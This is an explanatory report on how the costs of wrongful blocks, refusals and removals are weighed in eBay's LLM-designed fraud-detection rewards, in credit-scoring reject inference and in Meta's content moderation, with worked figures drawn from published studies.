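The reward written without examples multiplies each outcome by the payment's dollar weight but divides the total by the same weight at the end, so a $20 purchase counts as much as a $2,000 one. It also adds a penalty for blocking payments under $50. After the division, this penalty is only 1/200 of the ordinary one for a $10 purchase, so it does very little to protect people making small purchases.

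The reward written with examples also reverses eBay's requirement for stricter precision at the late checkpoint than at the early one, since its threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.2%. The reward written without examples raises the threshold from 5.6% to 6.7%, as intended.

### Why those prices did not fix the outcome

eBay does not have to use the thresholds that the rewards imply. After training, operators can treat the model's probability of blocking as a score and choose a cut-off for each checkpoint. Qu and colleagues evaluated all their models this way, selecting cut-offs that reached a target recall and then measuring precision:

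| Recall (dollars) | Older model | Human-written reward | Mixtral, no examples | Mixtral, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.6% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| 85% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |
| 90% | 51.3% | 55.7% | 57.4% | 58.0% |

The penalty for a wrongful block differed about elevenfold between the two Mixtral rewards, but precision differed by only about one percentage point. Because the search compared models only at a fixed recall, it favoured any reward that produced a good ranking of payments by how suspicious they were, with almost any penalty for a wrongful block.

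The figure of 0.006 is therefore not eBay's considered view of its customers. It would matter if a company took the same model and blocked every payment for which blocking scored higher than allowing it. An engineer who saw the good test results might not realise that those results depended on cut-offs chosen later.

The episode is also evidence against one argument for letting language models write rewards. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that these models are a natural source of rewards that match human intent because they learn human preferences and values from human text. Mixtral assigned two very different penalties to the same error, and the search had no step that would have corrected either. Human text may well contain views about how shops should treat honest customers, but a search that measures only precision at a given recall does not favor rewards that reflect those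 views.

### The 2026 reward and its hidden limit

eBay's newer system uses a larger language model, with about 27 billion parameters, and also learns from payments that the old system blocked. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones from February 2026. Nobody knows how many of the blocked payments were honest.

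For the approved payments, the reward is +2 for a correct block, −3 for a wrongful block and −2 for a missed fraud, each multiplied by the payment's weight. Before weighting, blocking a fraud instead of missing it gains 4 points and a wrongful block loses 3, so the threshold for blocking is a fraud probability of 3/7, or 43%. These rewards protect buyers far more than the 2025 rewards do, and Qu and colleagues describe them as leaning towards precision.

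However, the last line of the printed code limits every reward to between −2 and +2. For a payment with a weight of 1 or more, the penalty for a wrongful block shrinks from −3 or lower to −2, the same as for missing a fraud. The threshold for blocking falls to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. The limit also makes the penalty for blocking an honest $2,000 purchase no larger than the penalty for blocking a $20 one.

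How often this happens depends on the scale of the weights. The prompt defines a weight as the dollar amount multiplied by a sampling weight. If eBay uses plain dollars and the sampling weights are not very small, nearly all payments have weights above 1 and the 33% threshold applies. If it first rescales the amounts so that most weights are below about 0.6, the 43% threshold still applies to those payments. The paper does not give the scale. The code's comments connect the limit with the training updates, not with any judgement about buyers.

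### Different thresholds for different buyers

For payments that the old system blocked, the reward cannot depend on whether there was fraud. Instead, it pays the model for blocking when the newest risk score is high and for approving when the score is low. The language model wrote a separate threshold for each type of buyer, from 0.45 to 0.80. It also added a bonus for early blocks, which lowers the score at which blocking becomes the better choice at the early checkpoint by about 0.23:

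| Type of buyer | Printed threshold (applies at the late checkpoint) | Break-even score at the early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Guest, with no account login | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Returning after a long absence | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Occasional | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| New account | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Established and active | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Unknown | 0.80 | 0.57 |

According to comments in the code, these thresholds are based on statistics for each type of buyer. But if the risk score is an accurate probability, it already reflects the higher risk of guest purchases, and also lowering the threshold for guests gives less weight to the honest ones. At the late checkpoint, the threshold of 0.70 for established customers counts one wrongful block as 2.3 missed frauds, while the threshold of 0.45 for guests counts it as 0.8, so wrongly blocking an established customer is treated as almost three times as bad as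 wrongly blocking a guest. A lower threshold could still be justified if the score underestimated fraud among guests, but the paper gives no evidence on this.

Buyers returning after a long absence have the second-lowest threshold. In the prompt, eBay had warned the language model that the old system blocked too many of these buyers and asked it to be conservative.

The trained model may not be able to apply these differences fully. According to the paper, it receives the risk scores and the checkpoint but not the type of buyer. If a guest and an established customer have the same scores, the model has to treat them alike, so its threshold will be a compromise between the two.

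Qu and colleagues argue that a reward written as code is easy to audit, unlike the weights inside a neural network. The thresholds for each type of buyer support this, since anyone reading the code can find them. But Qu and colleagues call these thresholds peripheral and discuss them only briefly, and readers have to do some arithmetic to see the effect of the final limit.

### The price implied by the recall target

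At 80% recall, 55% of the dollars that the 2026 system blocked were fraudulent, compared with 47% for eBay's production model, which it would replace. At 90% recall, the figures were 36% and 30%, so even with the new system, 64% of the blocked dollars belonged to honest buyers. These results pool payments from April to July 2026, and individual months varied considerably.

The full results also show how the amount of honest purchases blocked rises with recall. The table gives that amount for every $100 of fraud in the test data, including fraud the system missed.

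| Recall | Honest dollars blocked per $100 of fraud | Additional honest dollars blocked per additional dollar of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | $37 | – |
| 71% | $44 | 1.3 |
| 75% | $54 | 2.3 |
| 80% | $65 | 2.4 |
| 85% | $98 | 6.6 |
| 90% | $161 | 12 |
| 95% | $610 | 89 |

For example, going from 85% to 90% recall catches about $5 more fraud and blocks about $62 more in honest purchases. That is worthwhile only if missing a dollar of fraud is at least 12 times as bad as blocking a dollar of honest purchases.

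Under the reward itself, stopping a dollar of fraud justifies blocking much less in honest purchases, only $1.30, or $2 once the limit applies. At either ratio, the best recall level in the table is about 71%, but eBay compares its systems at 80–90%. The choice of recall target therefore affects honest buyers more than the penalties in the reward do.

The recall targets also conflict with eBay's formal objective, which is to maximise the dollar value of fraud blocked minus that of honest purchases blocked. In the table, that difference is largest at 66% recall. By 85% it is negative, so blocking nothing would score higher. eBay may still have good reasons for a high target: a blocked buyer can try again with another card, and eBay earns only part of each sale, whereas a fraud can cost it or the seller the full amount. But if those are the reasons, the value placed on a wrongly blocked purchase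 again reflects only the losses of eBay and its sellers and leaves out the buyer's.

### Measuring errors for each group

According to the paper's ethics statement, "a false block harms a legitimate buyer", and any deployment should include human review, ways for buyers to get redress, and monitoring for unequal effects across groups. The paper itself gives no error rates by type of buyer, even though the data contain that information.

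Monitoring wrongful blocks depends on someone finding out which blocked buyers were honest and sharing the result. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) describes a three-month trial of Daredevil, a tool that asks suspicious buyers in a mobile app to verify their payment method. Daredevil approved 7,612 payments, of which only 12 later proved fraudulent, and blocked 4,862. The app's company did not share data on false positives, so the researchers could not report how many of the blocked payments were honest. The company nevertheless decided to adopt the tool.

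*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation, where the truth about every payment is known, to measure how card-fraud checks affect customers on two continents. Its model decides which payments need a second authentication. Its reward is +1 for each completed honest payment and −1 for each successful fraud or cancelled payment. During training, FAReL also records the decisions for each group and calculates several measures of fairness, including predictive equality, which is the difference between the groups' false positive rates.

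Five published models that Cimpean and colleagues trained only to maximise the reward earned rewards within about 5% of one another, but their average gaps in false positive rates ranged from roughly 1 percentage point to 6. Two of the models earned almost identical rewards, yet one had three times the gap of the other. A company that looked only at the reward would have no basis for choosing between them and could pick the one with the larger gap.

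FAReL can also train models with fairness measures as additional goals, then offer people a range of compromises to choose from. The simulation had only two groups and an artificially high fraud rate of about 10%, so the gaps may be a different size in real payments. But when several models perform equally well, comparing their errors by group before choosing one can probably reduce unfairness in real payments too, with almost no loss in performance.

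eBay could add such a comparison to its search for rewards. The program already reports precision and the amount blocked at each checkpoint to the language model, and it could report the false positive rate for guests, new accounts and established customers as well. It could calculate those rates only for payments that the old system had approved, which leaves out the buyers whom eBay was already turning away.

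## What does credit scoring show about people who are refused?

Lenders have the same blind spot as eBay, and researchers have studied it for decades. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. In lending, a false positive is a refusal of someone who would have repaid, and a false negative is a loan to someone who defaults. (Many credit researchers count repayment as the positive outcome and so swap the two terms.)

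### Why lenders do not see their wrongful refusals

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a lender adopts a model, people apply, the model scores them, and the lender observes repayment only for applicants whose score passes the cut-off. Outcomes that appear only for accepted cases are called selective labels. The lender can identify bad loans from defaults, but can't tell from the data which refusals were wrongful.

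Outcomes can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and refused 337,277 applicants. It may have refused anywhere from none of the people who would have repaid, if everyone it refused would have defaulted, to 88% of them, if everyone it refused would have repaid. Its repayment records alone cannot rule out either extreme.

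### How retraining confirms a refusal

Suppose a lender refuses any group whose estimated default rate is above 20%. It starts with 20 past loans in each of three groups, then receives 1,000 applications from each.

| | True default rate | Defaults in the first 20 loans | Decision | Defaults among the next 1,000 applicants | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 2 (10%) | Lend | 100 | 10% |
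| Group B | 30% | 2 (10%) | Lend | 300 | 30% |
| Group C | 10% | 6 (30%) | Refuse | Not observed | 30% |

The lender discovers its mistake about group B because it sees the defaults, but it never discovers its mistake about group C, so it keeps refusing that group even though 900 in every 1,000 would have repaid. Once it stops lending to group B, only 10% of its borrowers default, and the model appears from its records to be working well.

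Some lenders go further and label every refused applicant as a defaulter. The estimate for group C would then rise from 30% to 99% with no new evidence except the lender's own refusals.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates simulated this cycle in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), using data on borrowers in Taiwan, China and the United States. They trained a model on a random sample, let it choose the next clients, and retrained it on the outcomes of those it accepted. Precision and recall improved over time, although the model learned nothing about the people it wrongly refused. In a follow-up, *The Illusion of Improvement* (2026), they found that accuracy could rise while the model became worse at screening out defaulters. Everyone in these datasets had already received credit, so the simulations leave out people real lenders had turned away.

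Selective labels can also make a group look safer than it is. *Optimizing Acceptance Threshold in Credit Scoring using Reinforcement Learning* (Herasymovych, 2018) gives an example from the consumer lender Creditstar, whose rules allowed loans to unemployed people only if they looked low-risk in other respects. Most of those borrowers repaid on time, so a model trained on them might learn that unemployment is a sign of low risk.

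### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Reject inference methods fill in the missing outcomes. Whether they can work depends on how the lender made its decisions. If the data include every fact that influenced acceptance, accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded facts should default at the same rate, and statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random". But if a loan officer also refused people because of a court judgment that the data omit, the refused applicants may be riskier than accepted ones with the same recorded facts. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that these situations are difficult to tell apart because nobody can inspect the unrecorded facts.

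The main methods rely on different assumptions:

- **Extrapolation** applies a model trained on accepted applicants to the refused ones and treats its predictions as outcomes. It assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and any errors in the model feed back into its training.
- **Reweighting** gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. It makes the same assumption and also needs such people to exist. Under a strict cut-off, the lender has accepted nobody below it.
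- **Parceling** divides refused applicants into bands by score and assigns a default rate to each band, usually a higher one than for accepted applicants with similar scores. The lender has to guess how much higher.
- **Heckman's correction**, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, models acceptance and the outcome together.

Heckman's method starts by estimating each person's chance of acceptance. It then adds a correction term to the prediction:

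average outcome among accepted applicants = prediction from recorded facts + ρσλ

Here λ is larger for people who were unlikely to be accepted, σ is the spread of the unrecorded influences on the outcome, and ρ is their correlation with the unrecorded influences on acceptance. If ρ is zero, the correction disappears. The method can handle outcomes that are not missing at random, but it assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution.

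Kozodoi and colleagues had an unusually good sample for testing these methods. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. The researchers trained models on Monedo's ordinary data and tested them on the random sample. They counted a loan as "bad" if the borrower fell at least three months behind.

| Training method | Chance of ranking a bad borrower as riskier than a good one | Bad loans if the lender accepts the safest-looking 20–40% |
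|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| All refused applicants labelled bad | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Heckman's correction (two-step version) | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Parceling | 80.4% | 24.0% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 81.7% | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad did clear damage, while Heckman's correction, reweighting and parceling hardly changed the share of bad loans. Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method, did somewhat better. It labels only the refused applicants whose outcomes a simple model predicts most confidently, and stops when further labels no longer help. These results favour the sceptics described in *Reject Inference* (2025), who attribute any benefit to chance, over those who expect moderate gains.

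Heckman's correction can work better at lenders other than Monedo. In simulations reported in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, it beat self-learning when people overrode more than 20% of the model's decisions for reasons missing from the data. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so the lender had little of the problem that the correction is designed to solve.

Other lenders may not have enough information for any correction. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) returns to 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those default. An earlier study used reject inference on these data, but one of its authors now concludes that the data do not identify what the method was supposed to correct. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) proposes a more cautious method that combines outlier detection with a confidence requirement. This caution may avoid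 some bad guesses, but it helps least with the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones.

Kozodoi and colleagues found that correcting how a model is evaluated helped more than correcting how it is trained. In one simulation, testing a model on accepted applicants gave an estimate that 1.4% of the loans it approved would go bad, but the true figure for new applicants was 21%. Their method also includes refused applicants in the test and averages over the possible outcomes for those applicants, using an existing model's estimates as a starting point. At Monedo, this reduced the typical error in estimating the ranking measure from 12 percentage points to 1.

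### Accepting a few people at random

When a lender accepts applicants at random, it sees whether they repay and doesn't have to guess. In the earlier example, suppose the lender accepts 50 people from group C and 5 of them default. Its estimate falls from 30% to 16% (11 defaults in 70 loans), and it starts lending to the group. If a good loan earns 1 unit and a bad one loses 4, the test earns 25 units. The same test in a group with a true default rate of 30% would lose 25 units.

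Monedo's random sample also makes it possible to estimate how many people the company wrongly refused. In the random sample 66% of loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it approved in the ordinary way. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If these figures describe the same population, 16–27% of the people it refused would have repaid, and its false positive rate, the share of people who would have repaid but were refused, was between 28% and 64%. Monedo could not have worked out even this wide range from its own repayment records without the random loans.

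In the 2026 simulations by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, randomly approving 2–5% of refused applicants was enough to reveal how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Accuracy was highest with no random approvals, so a lender that judged the experiment by accuracy would cancel it.

The low cost is only the cost to the lender. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on about 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans. Random approval therefore helps people who can repay but may harm people who can't.

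Approving some applicants at random also raises legal problems. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, note that two people with identical applications can get different decisions, which may breach European non-discrimination law. Customers may also see a lottery as unfair. Lee and colleagues instead explore making approval more likely when the model is more uncertain about an applicant. This directs the experiments towards people the lender knows little about, often because lenders have excluded similar people in the past. In their simulations, this improved some measures of fairness without reducing the lender's returns, but they did not test it on real applicants.

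### eBay's unlabelled payments

eBay's 2026 reward, described earlier, is a form of reject inference, because it uses the newest risk model's estimate in place of the missing fraud labels on blocked payments.

Qu and colleagues expected the language model that wrote the reward to compare the new risk scores with the old ones. A high old score and a low new one could mean that eBay had blocked an honest buyer. The language model instead left out the old scores, which it described as outdated. This removes one direct influence of the old system but doesn't supply any missing outcomes. Qu and colleagues warn that if the old system blocked payments because of information the new models don't have, the reward may pass on the old system's bias.

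Adding the blocked payments to the training data raised precision by 4.7 percentage points at 80% recall and 3.0 points at 90%, compared with training on approved payments alone. But at 90% recall, the version trained only on approved payments did better in three of the four months. Blocked payments have no fraud labels, so these tests cannot show whether the new system is any fairer to buyers the old one blocked.

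Some evidence suggests that estimated labels can be useful in fraud detection. *SR-Fraud* (2026) compares estimated labels for blocked payments with true ones in a replay of past data. Recall rose by 12.3 percentage points with the estimated labels and 15.0 with the true ones, and both led the system to release the same family of payments. According to the paper, this agreement does not establish whether any individual blocked payment was honest.

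### Reinforcement learning in lending

For a thesis, Herasymovych built a reinforcement-learning system to set the acceptance threshold at Creditstar, which made unsecured loans of €24–1,200 for 5–90 days. Each week, the system used the previous week's acceptance rate to choose one of 20 minimum credit scores. Its reward was the company's profit. Because a loan's outcome could take months to become known, the system credited each profit or loss to the week the company issued the loan. *Using reinforcement learning to optimize the acceptance threshold* (Herasymovych, Märka and Lukason, 2019) is a later journal article on the same problem.

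When Creditstar lends to everyone with a score above 60, it sees only those borrowers' outcomes. It can therefore calculate what it would have earned with a minimum of 70, but not with a minimum of 50. Because of these selective labels, the system learns about stricter thresholds much more often than about more lenient ones. Herasymovych reports that this imbalance could distort what the system learned. When simulated default rates changed by 10%, the system did worse than a fixed threshold until he adjusted its settings.

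He then tested the system on 24 weeks of real applications from 2017. Creditstar had deliberately accepted some low-scoring applicants during that period, and he used their outcomes to estimate what would have happened if it had accepted everyone it refused. The system raised the minimum score from 65 to 75 and earned significantly more than the fixed threshold would have. He considers the period too short for firm conclusions.

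The reward counts only the lender's gains and losses. If Creditstar refuses someone who would have repaid, it forgoes a small profit, but the applicant's loss is not counted. The effect of a default on the borrower is not counted either. According to Herasymovych, accepting a bad borrower usually costs a lender more than five times as much as refusing a good one. At a ratio of five, the lender does best by refusing applicants whose default risk is above one in six (17%), which means accepting up to five wrongful refusals to avoid one default.

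Lenders can also treat scoring and approval as a single bandit problem, a type of reinforcement-learning problem in which the system receives a result only for the action it takes. The system's reward can include every cost of the lending process, but these are still the lender's costs. *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a later decision, how much a card customer may borrow, using simulated German data.

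### Why equal thresholds produce unequal errors

A lender can apply the same threshold to everyone and still wrongly refuse far more people in one group than in another. Suppose it refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%, and its risk estimates are accurate for both of these groups:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 5% default risk | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants with a 40% default risk | 200 | 600 |
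| Would repay | 880 | 740 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 120 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 49% |

Group Y has more people with a 40% risk, most of whom would repay. Among people who would repay, members of group Y are therefore more than three times as likely to be refused.

Poorer information can have a similar effect even if the risks are the same. Suppose another group has the same mix as group X, but its credit files are so thin that the lender can't distinguish 240 of the low-risk applicants from the 200 high-risk ones. The average risk of these 440 people is 21%, so the lender refuses them all. The false positive rate is then 40%, compared with 14% for group X.

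In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that US credit scores predicted default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit reports contained less useful information. Changing the scoring formula would therefore do little to help. Using a model of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the gap in approval rates. Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism and add that refusals can sustain it, because people who cannot borrow do not build a repayment record. Their evidence for this feedback comes from simulations.

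Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, calculated what it would cost a lender to equalise the errors. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account. Their hypothetical lender broke even at a default risk of 18%. They compared its profit under several rules with the most it could earn by choosing the most profitable threshold for each racial group:

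| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same score threshold for every group | 99.3% |
| Same false positive rate | 92.8% |
| Same false positive and false negative rates | 80.2% |
| Same acceptance rate | 69.8% |

On these figures, equal false positive rates would cost the lender about 7% of its profit, far less than equal acceptance rates would. The data are old, and the study treats a default on any account as a default on the new loan, so the exact percentages may not apply to a lender today.

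### Should lenders equalise false positive rates?

The main argument for equalising the error rates is that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever group they belong to. Under a single threshold, applicants lose out when the lender has poor information about their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that equalising the error rates shifts some of this loss to the lender, which gives it a reason to collect better information.

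The main objection is that it requires different thresholds for different groups, so a lender could have to refuse one applicant and accept another with the same estimated risk of default. Setting thresholds by race would conflict with American fair lending law.

Extra loans can also harm the people they are meant to help. To bring group Y's false positive rate down to 14%, the lender would have to accept about 432 of the group's high-risk applicants, of whom about 259 would repay and 173 would default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) simulated how loans affect borrowers' later credit scores, with repayment raising a score by 75 points and default lowering it by 150. With those values, the average score of the 432 new borrowers would fall by 15 points.

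With the same values, a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the risk of default is below one third. The lender in the example stops lending when the risk reaches 20%. Between 20% and 33%, more lending would cost the lender money but improve borrowers' scores on average. Above 33%, it would make both the lender and borrowers worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues therefore found that rules equalising acceptance or error rates could raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Their model covers only one round of lending, and a credit score does not measure everything a loan does for someone.

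A lender that wanted to equalise false positive rates would also have to measure them, which is difficult because it sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a lender can compare acceptance rates directly but has to predict refused applicants' outcomes to compare error rates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a precise trade-off between fairness and accuracy only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. Approving a small number of applicants at random would satisfy the second assumption, which a strict cut-off violates.

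Where thin credit files cause the gap, better information is the more attractive remedy because it can reduce wrongful refusals without adding defaults. If the groups' actual risks differ, a lender can equalise the rates only by accepting more risk in one group or refusing more good borrowers in the other. In that case, accepting more risk is easiest to justify where borrowers can still expect to benefit.

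### Where the comparison with moderation and fraud fails

Removing a post or blocking a payment as fraudulent implies that someone has broken a rule or a law, whereas refusing a loan does not. A lender can believe that an applicant is honest and will probably repay, and still reasonably refuse because the remaining risk is too high. A wrongful removal or block therefore carries a stigma that a refused loan usually does not, and a high probability of innocence is a stronger reason not to act.

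Lending also differs from moderation and fraud blocking in when the correct answer is settled. A post either breaks a rule or does not when the platform judges it, and a reviewer can read it again after removal. When a bank blocks a payment, the cardholder has either authorised it or not, and the bank can ask. Repayment would come only after the lender's decision. If the lender refuses, there is no loan, and there may be no fact about whether the applicant would have repaid it. Platforms and banks can therefore find many of their wrongful actions by rechecking a sample, whereas a lender looking for wrongful refusals has to make some of the loans it would otherwise refuse.

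## Who bears the errors of content moderation and takedown?

Meta rechecks a sample of the posts it removes to estimate how many of its removals are wrongful. Missed violations are harder to count, and most of the evidence on them comes from campaign groups that collected posts themselves.

### Meta's count of its own mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content, citing the number of mistakes it was making. It would still search automatically for illegal content and the most serious violations, but for milder ones it would rely more on users to report a post before it acted. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those actions may have been wrong. That estimate excludes actions against large spam attacks.

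Meta's later reports use different measures:

| Period | What Meta reported | Where |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% of removals possibly wrong | Not stated; excludes large spam attacks |
| First quarter of 2025 | Mistakes cut by half | United States |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Mistakes cut by more than 75% since the effort began | United States |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals wrong on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Worldwide |
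| End of first half of 2026 | About 9% wrong on Facebook, about 8% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The American figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) and the first worldwide ones from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). To produce the worldwide figures, Meta samples the content it acted against and has people label each item as violating or not. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may review the same item, with a third to break a tie, and the measure covers most but not yet all enforcement actions.

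Even if only a small share of removals are mistaken, they can affect many people. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta itself counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

The table also suggests that most of Meta's 75% cut in mistakes probably came from removing less content overall. If Meta used to make 100 removals, 15 of them wrong, a 75% cut leaves about 4 wrong removals. If those are 9% of all removals, Meta now makes only about 42, and correct removals have fallen from 85 to 38. This calculation is rough because it mixes American and worldwide figures, but precision improved far too little to account for the 75% cut by itself.

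### What Meta stopped removing

Automated removals of harmful content fell from 35 million pieces in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after it, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). The figures come from a campaign group's analysis of Meta's transparency reports. User reports made up little of the difference, rising from 3 million to 3.5 million.

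If one or two in ten of the 17.8 million removals Meta stopped making would have been mistakes, the change prevented between 1.8 and 3.6 million wrongful removals and left up between 14 and 16 million violations. The change was then an improvement only if one wrongful removal is at least as bad as four to nine missed violations. The true ratio could be lower, because Meta may have given up its least certain removals first. If half of those would have been mistakes, the ratio would be one to one. Meta also relaxed some of its rules at the same time, so some of the posts it left up no longer broke them.

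Hate speech removals fell the most. Meta removed 5.8 million items from Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, 79% fewer. When an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, for a plausible explanation in July 2026, he replied, "I truly don't know," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Fewer mistakes can explain only part of the fall. Even if two in ten of the earlier removals had been wrong, eliminating them all would account for about a quarter of it. Good agreed that some violating content may stay up because nobody reports it, and said Meta was monitoring this carefully.

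### Abuse aimed at members of Congress

The best-known attempt to measure the consequences is a June 2026 analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that has long criticised Meta. It covered nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress, 50 from each party, in the six months before and the six months after the change. Classifiers built on two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, sorted the comments. The group reported that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

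The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by it changes the picture:

| | Before | After | Per 100,000 comments, before | Per 100,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1,090 | 1,390 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 314 | about 540 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

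Bullying grew in exact proportion to the number of comments. The share of comments that were threats rose by about two thirds, and the share that were hateful rose by about 70%. If the abusive share had stayed the same, the growth in comments would have produced about 61,000 abusive comments, so that growth accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase.

That growth has causes besides weaker enforcement. Ynetnews reports that Meta had also started recommending political content more actively, which brings more strangers to a politician's page. A new administration took office in the same month, and the study had no comparison group to separate the administration's effect from Meta's. Threats rise with political events on other platforms too. Christopher reports in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* that, before the November 2026 midterms, CCDH found a fivefold increase in threats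 and wishes of harm against ten candidates on X.

CCDH checked its classifications by hand and reported an accuracy of about 79%. That can't be the accuracy over all 5.6 million comments, because a 21% error rate would mean more than a million errors, and only 78,000 comments were classed as abusive. If the figure means that about a fifth of the comments classed as abusive were not abusive, both counts are too high by a similar proportion and the tripling still holds.

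Meta said that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" and that it could not address the report's claims because CCDH had not shared the report before publication, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Ynetnews, citing *Wired*, says Meta had received specific examples of the comments in advance. It adds that many of the comments reportedly disappeared from Facebook shortly before the report came out.

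Both sides' figures could be right. Prevalence is the share of all content views that go to violating content, so abuse of 100 politicians could triple without visibly changing it. Meta had also changed its definition of a violation, so comments it now allows don't count towards prevalence, even if their targets find them abusive. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that Meta's figures for early 2025 probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms, because the new rules affect how the company assesses and reports hate speech.

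An earlier study has the same weakness as CCDH's. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between January and early April 2025 and rated them with its own classifier. JNS reports that antisemitic comments averaged 6.5 a day before 4 February and 29.9 a day from then on. But The Jerusalem Post notes that the total number of comments on those pages also increased significantly from the same date.

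### What happens when users report

Meta's new approach relies on reports to catch milder violations. In early 2026 ADL researchers anonymously reported 150 Instagram accounts and 103 posts linked to a white-supremacist movement, supporters of terrorist groups and sellers of extremist merchandise. They waited two weeks for each response. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, according to ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub*. For 20 accounts, Instagram replied that it could not review the report because its team was concentrating on the most severe cases.

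The 7% removal rate does not estimate Instagram's recall, because the ADL chose the items and judged for itself that they broke the rules, and Instagram may have disagreed about some of them. The 20 unreviewed reports are more informative, because Instagram had made no judgement on them. A platform that waits for reports but lacks the staff to read them will miss violations, however good its classifiers are.

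### Accounts banned by mistake

Meta's precision figures count pieces of content, so they don't show how many people lost an account. In 2025 tens of thousands of users complained that Meta had banned their Instagram or Facebook accounts in error, and more than 500 contacted the BBC, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Some had lost businesses or years of photographs. Meta had accused some of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and they feared the police might become involved. In June 2025 Meta admitted that a "technical error" had suspended Facebook Groups, but said it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in wrongful enforcement elsewhere, according to the BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem*.

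An accusation of this kind is unusually harmful because Meta has two routes to a permanent ban. For most violations, an account collects "strikes", which expire after a year, and loses features before it is banned, so a false positive usually leads to a removed post and a warning. For violations that Meta considers egregious, including posting child sexual exploitation content, a single finding is enough for a ban, so one false positive can result in the loss of the account.

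The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, first ruled on a permanent ban in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The decision reports that more than 750 public comments met the Board's terms. Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content when they had never posted anything like it. Others said that they could not appeal, that nobody had given them a reason, or that strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules. A few said they had opened a second account to pay for customer support, and that Meta then banned it for evading the first ban.

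These are the commenters' claims, and the Board did not test them. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in. The comments are good evidence of what a wrongful ban does to someone, but they don't show how common wrongful bans are. Meta has published no estimate of the share of its account bans that are wrong.

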